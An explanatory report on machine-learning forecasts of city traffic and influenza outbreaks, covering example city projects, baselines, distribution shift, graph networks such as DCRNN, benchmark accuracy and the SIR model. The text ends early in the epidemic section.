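# Machine-learning forecasts of traffic and epidemics in city government: reliability and oversight

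## What do cities forecast, and what do they use the forecasts for?

City governments use short-range forecasts to manage traffic and prepare for disease outbreaks, and some of those forecasts now come from machine-learning models. These models are fitted to records of past conditions and what followed them, then used to estimate what will follow from present conditions. A traffic model might predict the speed on one stretch of avenue 15 minutes ahead. Traffic engineers and police use such forecasts to time signals and divert vehicles. A disease model might predict the share of emergency-department visits due to influenza two weeks ahead, and hospitals and health departments use this kind of forecast to plan staffing and warn the public.

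Traffic and epidemic forecasting both involve series of measurements from many linked places, with strong daily or seasonal cycles, and some of the same model families are used for both. In practice, the two tasks differ mostly in timescale.

| | Traffic | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Speed or flow (vehicles per hour) on each road segment | Share of emergency visits due to a disease, or weekly hospital admissions |
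| Data source | Road detectors, cameras, radar, phone locations | Emergency-department records, hospital reports |
| Forecast horizon (how far ahead) | 5 to 60 minutes | One to four weeks |
| User | Control-room staff, traffic police, or the signal controller itself | Health departments, hospitals, the public |
| Decision | Length of green lights, diversions, alerts to officers | Staffing and beds, outreach, public warnings |
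| Earliest check | Minutes later, from the same detectors | Weeks later, once hospitals have reported, and subject to revision |

Operators of a model that forecasts traffic every five minutes can compare forecast with outcome 288 times a day on a single road segment. A weekly influenza forecast that runs from October to March allows about 26 comparisons a season. Readings five minutes apart are far from independent, so these counts overstate the difference, but it is still very large. A traffic engineer can notice within a morning that a model has gone wrong, while an epidemiologist may have been able to check only a handful of forecasts by the time the wave has peaked.

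Flu forecasts can take weeks to check. The 27 May edition of *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, contained data up to the week ending 23 May and forecasts up to the week ending 13 June. If the same four-day reporting lag held, nobody could score the forecasts for that final week before 17 June, three weeks after their release. Even then the score would be provisional, because late reports change the figure. Epidemiologists call this revision backfill.

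The data differ in kind as well as in speed. Road detectors count vehicles directly, but only where a city has paid to install them. Phone data can fill some of the gaps. Tuoi Tre News' *Beyond traffic predictions* (2026) describes how researchers at RMIT University Vietnam predict congestion from commuters' phone data and then work out which factors drove each prediction. Location mattered more than they expected, and some jams formed outside rush hour. The work is still research, and no city uses it, but its appeal for a city like Ho Chi Minh City, with some eight million motor vehicle users, is clear.

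Disease data are more indirect. The CDC divides the number of emergency visits with a discharge diagnosis of influenza by the number of all emergency visits in the same week. The percentage can rise because more people have influenza or because fewer people come in for other reasons. *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (Kim, Pasco and colleagues, 2026) uses this percentage because it is comparable between places of different size, whereas comparing raw counts would require knowing how many people each hospital serves. A city might want its own forecast because its influenza wave can peak at a different time from the state's. The paper reports that in the 2023–24 season the wave around Des Moines, Iowa, peaked nine weeks before the wave in the state as a whole, so officials there who planned by the state curve would have been preparing for a peak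 that had already passed.

### Forecasts, nowcasts and projections

People use the word "forecast" loosely for several products. The *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026), from MADMC, a disease-modelling centre at the University of Minnesota, separates them by purpose.

- A forecast predicts an outcome in the near future, typically one to four weeks ahead for influenza, from the data available on the day of issue.
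- A nowcast estimates the level of something today or this week, when the reports on it are still incomplete.
- A scenario projection covers months or years and answers a "what if" question, for example how many people would need hospital care if vaccine uptake among older adults fell by 10, 20 or 30%.

Nowcasting has to fill larger gaps in epidemic data than in traffic data. Road detectors report within seconds or minutes, so the current state of a well-instrumented road is largely known, and traffic nowcasts mostly estimate conditions on streets without detectors. Hospital data take far longer to complete. The CDC's nowcasts of influenza admissions cover the previous seven weeks because reports for all of those weeks are still coming in. According to Gavi's *The Elusive Goal of Nationwide Disease Prediction*, reporting delays at local hospitals had limited the usefulness of the Massachusetts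 health department's dashboards on severe respiratory illness, and in 2024 the department worked with university researchers on models to fill the gaps. The models let it include recent emergency visits and admissions that it would otherwise have had to leave out.

The line between nowcast and forecast is less clear than the definitions suggest. When the CDC issued its forecasts on Wednesday 27 May, the first week they covered was already half over, since it ended on 30 May. The last week was three weeks beyond the latest data but only about two and a half weeks beyond the day of issue. This may be why descriptions of FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, disagree about how far ahead it forecasts. MADMC gives up to two weeks, while *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* lists horizons of one, two and three weeks for the 2024–25 season. A hospital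 manager who reads "three weeks ahead" needs to know which date the weeks are counted from.

A projection calls for a different kind of caution, because nobody can check it against what happened unless the conditions it assumed came about. The same caution applies when traffic departments simulate what a long lane closure or a new flyover would do to the surrounding streets.

### Advice to people and commands to equipment

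An advisory forecast goes to a person, who can discount it, combine it with other knowledge or ignore it. Published influenza forecasts are all advisory, so a nurse's shift changes only if someone reads the forecast and decides to change it. CSTE's *CalCAT Californias use of infectious disease modeling in public health response* (2026) reports that California's health department recently added a tab of respiratory virus forecasts to its public dashboard. These are ensemble forecasts, which combine the output of several models.

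Traffic forecasts can also control traffic lights directly. In adaptive signal control, the timing of the lights changes with measured or forecast traffic instead of following a fixed plan. A reactive controller lengthens a green light because cars are already queuing, while a predictive controller does so because a model expects a queue in, say, ten minutes. Cities and newspapers describe both as artificial intelligence, so readers often have to check a project's details to learn which one a city is buying.

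**Cyberabad, India (February 2026).** The Cyberabad police, whose area includes Hyderabad's IT corridor, considered a traffic system from the Swiss firm Transcality. According to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026), the firm would build a virtual model of the area's main roads and signals, load it with past congestion data, and feed it live data from junction cameras and Google location services. The system would forecast congestion and retime the signals automatically. After a crash, the same system would predict how the jam would spread to nearby roads and alert traffic staff. In the example given of signal control, the light on the road from Rayadurgam to Khajaguda would stay green longer once heavy traffic "is detected" there, which is a response to existing traffic rather than a forecast.

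The project was also less advanced than some coverage implied. Despite its headline, Asianet Newsable's *Cyberabad Police to adopt AI traffic tech based on European standards* reports only that the police commissioner directed officials to examine whether such technology is feasible. Hyderabad's municipal corporation has since started a separate scheme for 429 signal locations, including Cyberabad's. The New Indian Express' *Artificial Intelligence to take the wheel at 429 traffic signals in Hyderabad* describes signal control based on real-time conditions. A university team is still writing the project report, and pilots are to follow. The article does not mention the police proposal, and it is unclear what happened to it.

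As of May 2026, Zagreb, Croatia, planned to install camera-equipped signals that react to measured traffic at 12 locations, at an estimated cost of €1 million. tportal's *U Zagreb stiže prometni 'Big Brother'* describes narrow-angle sensors that detect vehicles up to 60 metres before the lights, wide-angle sensors that cover the last 25 metres, and analysis done in the cameras. The system uses machine learning to recognise vehicles, pedestrians and number plates. The article describes no traffic prediction beyond the few seconds a car needs to cover 60 metres.

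These sites would feed a control centre that already exists. Lider's *Uz rekordni budžet za digitalizaciju Zagreb cilja na promet bez gužvi* reports that 165 junctions are connected to it and that all 487 of the city's signalised junctions are to be connected by 2028. The plans grew in October, and Carevski (2026), in *Kreće ključna faza prometnog megaprojekta u Zagrebu*, reports that 48 new smart signals are on the way. Večernji.hr's *Na 48 križanja u Zagrebu stižu pametni semafori, senzori i kamere* describes them as a means of watching traffic in real time and reprogramming lights during roadworks or after a crash, which is again measurement followed by response.

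**West Allis, United States (in operation, September 2026).** This Wisconsin city faces years of diverted traffic while the state rebuilds the nearby I-94 motorway. On 18 September, the city announced that it had equipped 12 junctions along West Greenfield Avenue with a system from the company NoTraffic, using about $770,000 of state money. Video and radar sensors measure the traffic, and the system adjusts the signals in real time. The city credits the system with shorter delays but does not claim that it makes forecasts.

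**Metropolitan influenza forecasts, United States.** The Flu MetroCast Hub, a shared site for local forecasts, currently publishes the expected share of emergency visits due to influenza up to three weeks ahead for some states and metropolitan areas. The forecasts are advisory, and a city health department can consult them without running its own model. Forecast areas may not match city boundaries, however. In a separate retrospective test, Kim and colleagues used health service areas, which follow patterns of hospital use and usually span several counties.

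Of the three traffic projects, only the Cyberabad proposal involves forecasting, and in February 2026 the police there were still examining whether it was feasible. These are only a few examples, but they show that an "AI traffic" announcement isn't necessarily evidence about forecasting. A reactive system depends on its sensors, and a broken camera leaves it without the data it needs, a risk that tportal raises in Zagreb's case along with the need for human supervision. A predictive system has the same weakness, but it can also fail when its sensors are working if its forecast for the next half hour is wrong.

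### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

An error figure means little by itself. An average error of three kilometres an hour in forecasting the speed on a road may be excellent or worthless, depending on how much the speed changes over the forecast period. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a baseline, a simple rule that requires no learning. The usual choice is the last-value baseline, which assumes that the latest observed value will persist. If y(t) is the value at time t and h is the forecast horizon, the baseline forecast for time t + h is y(t). A model that cannot beat this rule adds no accuracy.

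The baseline is harder to beat when little is changing. Road speeds rarely change much in five minutes, and influenza levels barely change in summer. In the CDC's edition of 27 May, the latest observed share of emergency visits was 0.2%, and the ensemble forecast a share between 0% and 0.5% for mid-June. Repeating the 0.2% figure would probably have done well too. Health departments need warning of a sharp rise or a change of direction, but the CDC cautions that its ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes and says its accuracy had slipped at such moments that same season. An average over a whole year can hide this because quiet weeks far outnumber weeks of rapid change.

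The range from 0% to 0.5% is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Teams that submit to FluSight give their forecasts as percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, and readers can build intervals from them. For example, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval. An interval is more useful than a single number to someone deciding how many beds to keep free, provided that outcomes fall inside such intervals about as often as stated.

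Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's intervals, shows whether those intervals are as reliable as stated. For 95% intervals, it should be close to 95%. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the local model's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90.5% of the time at one week ahead and 72% of the time at four weeks. A hospital that took the four-week intervals at face value would expect the outcome to fall outside them one time in twenty, but it fell outside them more than one time in four. Intervals also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since one from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome but gives no information.

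### When the data in use differ from the data in training

All of these measures describe the past. They carry over to next month only if next month resembles the period in which somebody measured them, and the standard way to make that condition precise uses two probability distributions. Let x stand for the model's inputs, such as recent readings, the hour and the weather, and let y stand for the outcome. The training data follow a distribution P(x, y), and the data the model meets in use follow Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), there are two places where the difference can lie:

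- Covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). The inputs change, but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes.
- Concept drift: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). The same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

Suppose West Allis had trained a forecasting model on West Greenfield Avenue before the motorway works began. Once drivers leave I-94, the avenue carries volumes at eleven in the morning that it used to carry only at rush hour, or never. This is covariate shift if a given volume still affects traffic as it did before. Now suppose a contractor closes one lane and the model has no input that records the closure. This is concept drift, because a volume that used to flow freely now produces a queue.

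For influenza, covariate shift might be a winter in which the virus reaches levels above anything in the training data but still spreads by the old pattern. This is a concern because records are short. Kim and colleagues had three seasons of data, and for each season they tested, they trained the model on the other two and on the weeks already past. Concept drift might come from a new strain that spreads faster, so that the same three weeks of counts precede a steeper climb. It can also come from changes in reporting. If hospitals stop reporting between one week and the next, reported admissions fall even though the wards are just as full. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* leaves out data from 27 April to 31 October 2024 because of a pause in mandatory hospital reporting. With one of its weekly forecasts, the agency also listed California, New York, Texas and the country as a whole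 among the places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data, and warned that low reporting could affect the forecasts' validity.

Covariate shift and concept drift can increase a model's error in different ways. Let e(x) be the model's expected error at inputs x. Its average error in use is the average of e(x) over Q(x), the distribution of inputs in use. Covariate shift changes how often each x occurs but leaves e(x) unchanged. It increases the average error when the new conditions are ones the model learned badly because it had few examples of them. More examples of those conditions would help, and the old data remain valid. Concept drift changes e(x) itself. Even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would now be wrong, and further training on old data would reinforce the mistake.

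The kind of shift a city faces depends partly on what it chose to measure. If the traffic model has an input for lane closures and enough past closures to learn from, roadworks are a case of covariate shift, in which x takes an unusual value but the model has already learned how x relates to y. No such input is available for a strain of influenza that nobody has yet identified.

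## How is city traffic forecast, and how accurately?

Traffic forecasts start from measurements of vehicles already on the road. The classic instrument is the loop detector, a coil of wire under the road that detects the metal of each vehicle passing over it. Cameras can also count vehicles, using software that recognises them in the picture. Navigation services match the positions sent by their users' phones to stretches of road and calculate how fast those users are moving.

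Engineers use these records to calculate flow, speed or density. *A comprehensive review of traffic flow prediction* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines flow as the number of vehicles passing a point in a given period, speed as the average speed of those vehicles at that point, and density as the number of vehicles per unit length of road at a given moment. Flow can be low because the road is nearly empty or because traffic is jammed. Speed distinguishes the two cases, and most of the results below are for speed.

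Errors in the measurements carry over into the forecasts. Di, Qian and Osorio (2025), in *Special Issue on Machine Learning Methods for Urban Passenger Mobility*, describe one way to catch faulty detectors. Vehicles that enter a junction must also leave it, so a mismatch between inflow and outflow suggests that a nearby sensor is miscounting. Phone data come only from people who chose to use a particular app, and they may not drive like everyone else. The data are also sparse on quiet streets. Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues (2025), in *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling*, found that between 5% and 25% of the speed values in one large city were missing, depending on the time of day, because too few of the navigation service's users had driven down those streets.

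Suppose that at 7:30 a.m. traffic controllers want to know what the speed at one detector will be at 8:30. Software first averages the readings over five-minute windows, which gives 12 numbers per detector for the past hour. The forecast is also 12 numbers, covering the coming hour. The third is the forecast for 15 minutes ahead, the sixth for 30 minutes and the twelfth for 60.

### Historical averages and ARIMA

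The simplest method, the historical average, predicts the typical value for that time and day. In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) used a version that forecasts the speed at 8:30 this Wednesday by averaging the speeds at 8:30 on the last four Wednesdays. Because it ignores traffic in the past hour, this method is as accurate an hour ahead as five minutes ahead, but its forecast doesn't change if there is a crash at 7:20.

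ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, works the other way round and relies on the most recent readings. In the form that Li and colleagues used, the forecast for the next five minutes is

ŷ(t+1) = c + φ₁·y(t) + φ₂·y(t−1) + φ₃·y(t−2) + ψ·e(t)

Here y(t) is the latest speed, e(t) is the error of the previous forecast, and c, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and ψ are numbers fitted to past data. This version leaves out the "integrated" part, which would forecast changes in speed instead of speeds. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own forecasts in place of readings that do not exist yet. Each detector has its own equation, which does not include traffic at the next detector down the road.

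### How a graph network makes a forecast

A spatio-temporal graph network forecasts conditions at many linked places at once, using their recent history and the links between them. Disease forecasters use the same design, with regions in place of traffic detectors. Li and colleagues introduced one such network, DCRNN, in 2017, and it remains a common reference point for newer ones.

The first step is to draw the graph. Each detector becomes a node, and the weight of the link from detector i to detector j depends on the distance between them:

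W(i,j) = exp(−dist(i,j)² / σ²) if dist(i,j) ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise

The distance is the driving distance from i to j. Two detectors on opposite carriageways may stand a few metres apart, but a driver would have to turn around at an interchange to get from one to the other, so the weight between them is small or zero. The standard deviation of the distances, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows, and any link longer than the cut-off κ has a weight of zero.

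The second step mixes each detector's reading with those of its neighbours. Li and colleagues call this operation diffusion convolution:

X(:,p) ⋆ f = Σ from k = 0 to K−1 of [ θ(k,1)·(D_O⁻¹W)^k + θ(k,2)·(D_I⁻¹Wᵀ)^k ] · X(:,p)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- X is a table with one row per detector and one column per measured quantity, and X(:,p) is column p, for example all the current speeds.
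- ⋆ f stands for applying the filter f, which consists of the weights θ, across the graph.
- W is the table of link weights, and Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, which reverses the direction of every link.
- D_O is a table with each detector's total outgoing weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. D_I holds the incoming totals in the same way.
- D_O⁻¹W divides each row of W by its total, so that multiplying by it takes a weighted average over a detector and those just downstream. D_I⁻¹Wᵀ does the same for those just upstream.
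- k is the number of steps along the graph, and K is the number of terms in the sum.
- θ(k,1) and θ(k,2) are the weights for k steps downstream and k steps upstream. Training sets them.

For example, suppose three detectors, A, B and C, are on a one-way road, in the order in which drivers pass them. Neighbours are 0.83 km apart, σ is 1 km and the cut-off κ is 1.5 km. The weight from A to B is exp(−0.83²), or about 0.5, and the weight from B to C is the same. C is 1.66 km from A, beyond the cut-off, so the weight from A to C is 0. Each detector is 0 km from itself, so its weight to itself is 1. The weights against the direction of traffic are all 0.

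| From | To A | To B | To C | Total (D_O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Traffic is moving at 60 mph at A and B, but a queue at C has cut the speed there to 30. One step downstream gives B the value (1 × 60 + 0.5 × 30) / 1.5 = 50. One step upstream gives C the value (0.5 × 60 + 1 × 30) / 1.5 = 40, where the divisor is C's incoming total. With K = 2, the sum has terms only for k = 0 and k = 1, and the k = 0 terms leave the speeds unchanged. In this example, the weights are θ(0,1) = 0.3, θ(0,2) = 0.2, θ(1,1) = 0.4 and θ(1,2) = 0.1.

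| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed now (k = 0) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| One step downstream (k = 1) | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| One step upstream (k = 1) | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Result of the convolution | 60 | 56 | 31 |

For B, the result is 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 56. B's value has dropped although traffic there has not yet slowed. This is useful because queues grow backwards from a blockage, and Li and colleagues note that traffic ahead influences future speed more than traffic behind. A third term, for k = 2, would extend the effect to A, whose downstream average would fall to 56.7.

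The real network performs many such calculations with different weights and passes the results through further non-linear functions. It also has to deal with time. DCRNN processes the 12 past readings in order and keeps a running summary, H, which it updates at every step:

H(t) = u·H(t−1) + (1 − u)·C(t)

C(t) is a candidate summary calculated from the new readings and the old summary. u is a number between 0 and 1, also calculated from the data, that sets how much of the old summary to keep. Both calculations use diffusion convolution, so every update takes account of the neighbouring detectors. A second part of the network, the decoder, starts from the final summary and produces the 12 forecasts one after another, using each one as an input to the next.

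Li and colleagues trained the network by running it on past data, comparing its forecasts with what happened, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the average error. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% to choose settings and 20% for the final test. In use, the decoder has to take its own previous forecast as input for the next step, because the true reading is not yet available. A decoder trained only on true readings does worse in use because its errors build up. The researchers therefore fed it true readings at first and gradually replaced more of them with its own forecasts.

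### Accuracy on the standard datasets

Researchers test most new neural networks on the same two datasets of motorway speeds, which Li and colleagues introduced in their current form. METR-LA covers 207 loop detectors in Los Angeles County between March and June 2012. PEMS-BAY covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area for about six months from January 2017. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Li and colleagues published the following results, in miles per hour.

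| | METR-LA, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| ARIMA | 3.99 | 5.15 | 6.90 | 1.62 | 2.33 | 3.38 |
| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 1.38 | 1.74 | 2.07 |

DCRNN beats both older methods at every horizon, but its lead over the historical average shrinks quickly. On METR-LA, its error is 33% lower at 15 minutes and 13% lower at an hour. At one hour, ARIMA does worse than the historical average on both datasets, as does a neural network without a graph on METR-LA, with an error of 4.37. Traffic in the past hour becomes less useful for forecasting as the horizon grows, while the time of day becomes more useful.

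Newer networks have reduced the errors further. *ST-GFM* (2026) compares a new network with twelve others, including Graph WaveNet, a widely used graph network from 2019. On METR-LA, Graph WaveNet's errors are 2.69, 3.07 and 3.53 mph at 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The new network's error is 5.0% lower at 15 minutes and 12.2% lower at 60, or about 2.56 and 3.10 mph. The margin grows with the horizon, so the new network's 30-minute error must be between 2.7 and 2.9 mph. On PEMS-BAY, its error is about 19% lower than Graph WaveNet's from 30 minutes on. *Message-Passing State-Space Models* (2025) gives Graph WaveNet's one-hour error on that dataset as 1.95 mph, so the new network's would be roughly 1.6 mph.

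In the nine years since DCRNN, researchers have cut the one-hour error by about half a mile per hour on each dataset. The best networks' one-hour error is now about 25% lower than the historical average's on METR-LA and about 45% lower on PEMS-BAY.

Neither Li and colleagues nor *Message-Passing State-Space Models* includes a last-value baseline, the most important comparison at short horizons. ARIMA is the nearest substitute, since it too depends on the last few readings, and on PEMS-BAY at 15 minutes it comes within a quarter of a mile per hour of DCRNN. A plain last-value forecast might do nearly as well there. The network in *ST-GFM* anchors its forecasts to a persistence term, so its designers evidently considered persistence useful.

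Papers calculate even the historical average differently. *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) describes it as the average of past data from the same time of day, whereas Li and colleagues also matched the day of the week. *Message-Passing State-Space Models* reports a one-hour error on METR-LA of 6.99 mph for the baseline labelled "HA" and 3.17 mph for its own network. Li and colleagues found an error of 4.16 mph for the historical average. The network's error is 55% lower than the first baseline's and 24% lower than the second's, so citing only the larger improvement would mislead readers about how much the network adds.

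The apparent accuracy of a forecast also depends on the error measure. The root mean squared error gives large misses more weight because it squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root. Misses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 mph have a mean absolute error of 3 and a root mean squared error of 4.6. By root mean squared error, DCRNN's one-hour error on METR-LA is 7.59, less than 3% below the 7.80 of the historical average, a table of typical speeds. The network in *Message-Passing State-Space Models* has an error of 6.86. Large misses matter most to a traffic controller because they tend to occur when a jam forms or clears at an unexpected time. By the measure that gives these misses more weight, the networks improve modestly on the historical average.

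Rankings at the top can also change with the measure. On PEMS-BAY, the network in *ST-GFM* has the lowest mean absolute error of the thirteen methods at every horizon, but the network from *T-Graphormer* (2025) has the lowest root mean squared error. Their mean absolute errors at one hour differ by about 0.05 mph. On METR-LA, the one-hour gap between the *ST-GFM* network and TITAN, another of the thirteen, is about as large as the uncertainty from training the *ST-GFM* network several times with different random starting weights. A city choosing between such models would do better to compare their running costs.

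METR-LA is consistently harder to forecast than PEMS-BAY. *T-Graphormer* attributes this to METR-LA's more variable speeds, which have a standard deviation of 19.5 mph, against 9.4 mph for PEMS-BAY. *SIMBAD* (2026) gives another reason. Its network looks for similar situations in past data, on the assumption that if the last hour resembled the same hour a week earlier, the next hour will too. That assumption holds much less well on METR-LA than on another set of Californian detectors, and the network does comparatively poorly on METR-LA.

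LargeST, a much larger collection released in 2023, is the third common test. On its San Diego portion, using data from 2019, *SIMBAD* reports errors 3.18% lower on average than those of the best competing models. Improvements of this size are typical, and there may be a limit to how well the past hour's readings can predict traffic. In *A General ReLearner*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show pairs of San Diego detectors whose recent readings were nearly identical but whose later readings diverged. They built an add-on to correct for such cases and tested it with 14 networks on 11 datasets. It reduced errors by 21% in the best case.

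### How much do the newer networks add?

ARIMA's poor results may exaggerate the advantage of newer models, because the version in Li and colleagues' table used three past readings and had no information about the time of day. Graph networks usually receive both a longer history and the time.

In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on fairer terms. They gave each detector its own linear model with 12 past readings, fitted a separate equation for each forecast horizon so that errors would not build up, and in some versions added the time of day. On METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and four other traffic datasets, these changes substantially reduced the neural networks' lead but did not eliminate it.

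Martin and colleagues' analysis of the data helps explain why. The traffic speed at a detector correlates strongly with earlier speeds there. It also correlates with speeds at neighbouring detectors, but most of that information is already in the detector's own record, because the whole road slows down at rush hour. After they removed this overlap, the remaining correlation was fairly small, though it persisted over long lags. A graph network can use this remaining correlation, unlike a model of a single detector. Their measure detects only linear relations between neighbours, so it may understate what the graph contributes.

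*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, reports that careful studies have found a well-constructed historical average surprisingly hard to beat, and that the gains of elaborate networks are often smaller than the headline comparisons suggest. It also reports that the most effective networks now derive their graph from the data rather than from the road map. This may mean that the road map is a poor guide to how traffic at one place affects another. When researchers tune every new design on the same two or three sets of motorway detectors, some of the improvement may not carry over to other roads.

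The survey's answer to its own criticism is that deployed systems clearly work. This is a weak reply, because those systems might work just as well with a simpler model. Experiments by Li and colleagues offer better support. When they removed the links between detectors from DCRNN and kept its size about the same, its error rose considerably. A variant that ignored the direction of traffic and used a different type of convolution was almost as accurate as DCRNN 15 minutes ahead (an error of 2.80 mph against 2.77), but less so an hour ahead (3.81 against 3.60). The links seem to help, and they help more at longer horizons. A test on city streets provides better evidence on whether they justify an elaborate network.

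### From motorways to city streets

*Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* (2025) notes that the sensors in the METR-LA and PEMS-BAY datasets are mainly on major highways, and that datasets with smaller roads are lacking. Motorways have no red lights, pedestrian crossings, parked vans or buses pulling out. On a city street, the average speed over five minutes may depend as much on the number of red lights in that time as on how busy the street is.

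Velikonivtsev and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Yandex, addressed this gap with data from two large cities. Their datasets cover every road segment, more than 50,000 in one city and nearly 100,000 in the other, at five-minute intervals from July to November 2024. Links in the graph follow the actual street layout and permitted turns. The researchers also included the last-value baseline that the motorway studies lack. The table shows each method's average error in forecasting speed as a percentage of that baseline's error.

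| Method | Smaller city | Larger city |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 100 | 100 |
| Same time one week earlier | 129 | 125 |
| Segment's overall mean speed | 128 | 129 |
| Linear model | 93 | 92 |
| STGCN | 88 | out of memory |
| Graph WaveNet | 83 | 86 |
| DCRNN | 82 | 84 |
| GRUGCN | 74 | 80 |
| SVR-GNN (simple graph network) | 73 | 75 |

For speed, the most accurate simple rule is to predict that the last observed value will repeat. A linear model reduces that rule's error by only 7 or 8%, while the four established graph networks (STGCN, Graph WaveNet, DCRNN and GRUGCN) reduce it by 12 to 26%. For traffic volume, the value from a week earlier is a better forecast than the last value in both cities, and DCRNN does slightly worse than the linear model in the smaller city. A city should therefore test a model against more than one baseline, because the best simple rule depends on what the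 model predicts.

The most accurate method, SVR-GNN, is also among the simplest. It compresses each segment's recent history into a single list of numbers and then averages over neighbouring segments, whereas DCRNN processes the readings one after another. SVR-GNN took about six minutes of computing time to produce forecasts for the larger city, while DCRNN took 177 minutes and STGCN ran out of memory. Researchers can overlook these demands on time and memory when they work with 207 detectors.

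These results deserve some caution because SVR-GNN is the researchers' own design and they limited training to 12 hours per model, which handicaps networks that train slowly. The value from one week earlier is also a cruder rule than an average over several weeks, which might have done better. Even so, the comparison supports a middle position in the dispute, that information about neighbouring streets improves the forecasts and a simple network is enough to use it.

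An average error over all segments can mislead a traffic department because it gives a quiet side street the same weight as a main road. Velikonivtsev and colleagues found that the segments shared by the largest number of shortest routes across the city, often high-capacity main roads, were congested less often than others but accounted for much more of the total delay because they carry so many vehicles. A model could therefore have a low average error but forecast poorly on the roads where delay affects the most drivers. The same study found that delays on distant segments were more closely correlated during rush hour, when congestion spreads further through the network. A department that wants to use forecasts to set signals would need to know the error on its main roads at rush hour, which few published results report separately.

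All the accuracy figures so far are also averages over mostly ordinary traffic, so they give little information about accuracy during a crash or a flood.

### Projections years ahead

Planners deciding on a new road or bus lane want to know what traffic will be like years from now. Anton Rozhkov, Pranav Nitin Motarwar and Rudra Patil of New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built a tool for this, described in *Geospatial AI Applications for Reducing Traffic Congestion and Guiding Planning Decisions* (2026). It combines traffic projections and a map of congested places with a language model that answers planners' questions about them. Correio do Estado's *Antes mesmo de uma rua existir, a IA pode ajudar a prever* reports that the tool is meant to run on a city's own servers because many agencies hesitate to share transport data with commercial chatbots.

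Researchers used New York traffic counts from 2009 to 2024 to compare ARIMA with an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series step by step and keeps a running summary, much as DCRNN does, but without a graph. On data from 2021 to 2024, the LSTM's root mean squared error was 343 vehicles a day, 18% lower than ARIMA's 418. The LSTM projected that average daily traffic would rise from 12,540 vehicles in 2025 to 19,680 in 2029.

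The projected increase from 2025 to 2029 is 7,140 vehicles, a rise of 57% in four years, or about 12% a year. The test error of 343 vehicles is under 3% of the 2025 level and less than a twentieth of the projected increase, but it shows only that the model followed traffic from 2021 to 2024. It would be evidence for the 2029 forecast only if the researchers had made the test forecasts four or five years in advance, and a four-year test period leaves little room for that. The published summary of results compares the LSTM only with ARIMA, so it is unclear whether the LSTM beat the simple assumption that next year's traffic will equal this year's.

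A model could project 57% more traffic for several reasons even if no such increase is likely. Traffic in many cities fell sharply in 2020 and then recovered, and a model fitted to those years may treat the recovery as a lasting trend. If an LSTM uses its own forecasts as inputs, its errors can also grow with each step. The choice of counting locations could be another cause. A figure of 12,540 vehicles a day is far too low for all of New York, so it is presumably an average per counting location. That average would rise if the city counted more of its busy roads in later years, even if traffic on every road stayed the same.

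To justify the projection, the researchers would need to show steady growth at locations where the city counted traffic throughout the period. They would also need to identify a cause, such as a large increase in population, car ownership or deliveries, and explain how roads already full at rush hour could take the extra vehicles. A fair test would be to train the model on data up to, say, 2015 and compare its projection for 2019 with that year's counts. The projection should also come with a prediction interval, which would probably be wide over four years. Correio do Estado reports that the researchers warn planners to treat the figures as forecasts, not certainties.

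Part of the projection can be checked before 2029. At a constant rate of growth, the average would reach about 14,000 vehicles a day in 2026, so a count well below that would cast doubt on the later figures. Until then, the study's map of past congestion is probably more useful to planners, because it does not depend on the projection. It shows heavy congestion returning to the same corridors year after year, with Manhattan the worst affected borough, followed by Brooklyn and Queens.

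## How is an outbreak forecast, and how accurately?

Outbreak forecasters work from counts of reported illness. Some models simulate how an infection passes from person to person and relate the result to those counts. Others, like the traffic models, use only patterns in past numbers.

### The SIR model

The standard simulation, the SIR model, divides a population of N people into three groups. S is the number who are susceptible to infection, I the number who are infectious, and R the number who have recovered or died. Three equations describe how the groups change:

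dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Since only the share S/N can still catch the disease, each infectious person infects β·S/N people per day. The recovery rate γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

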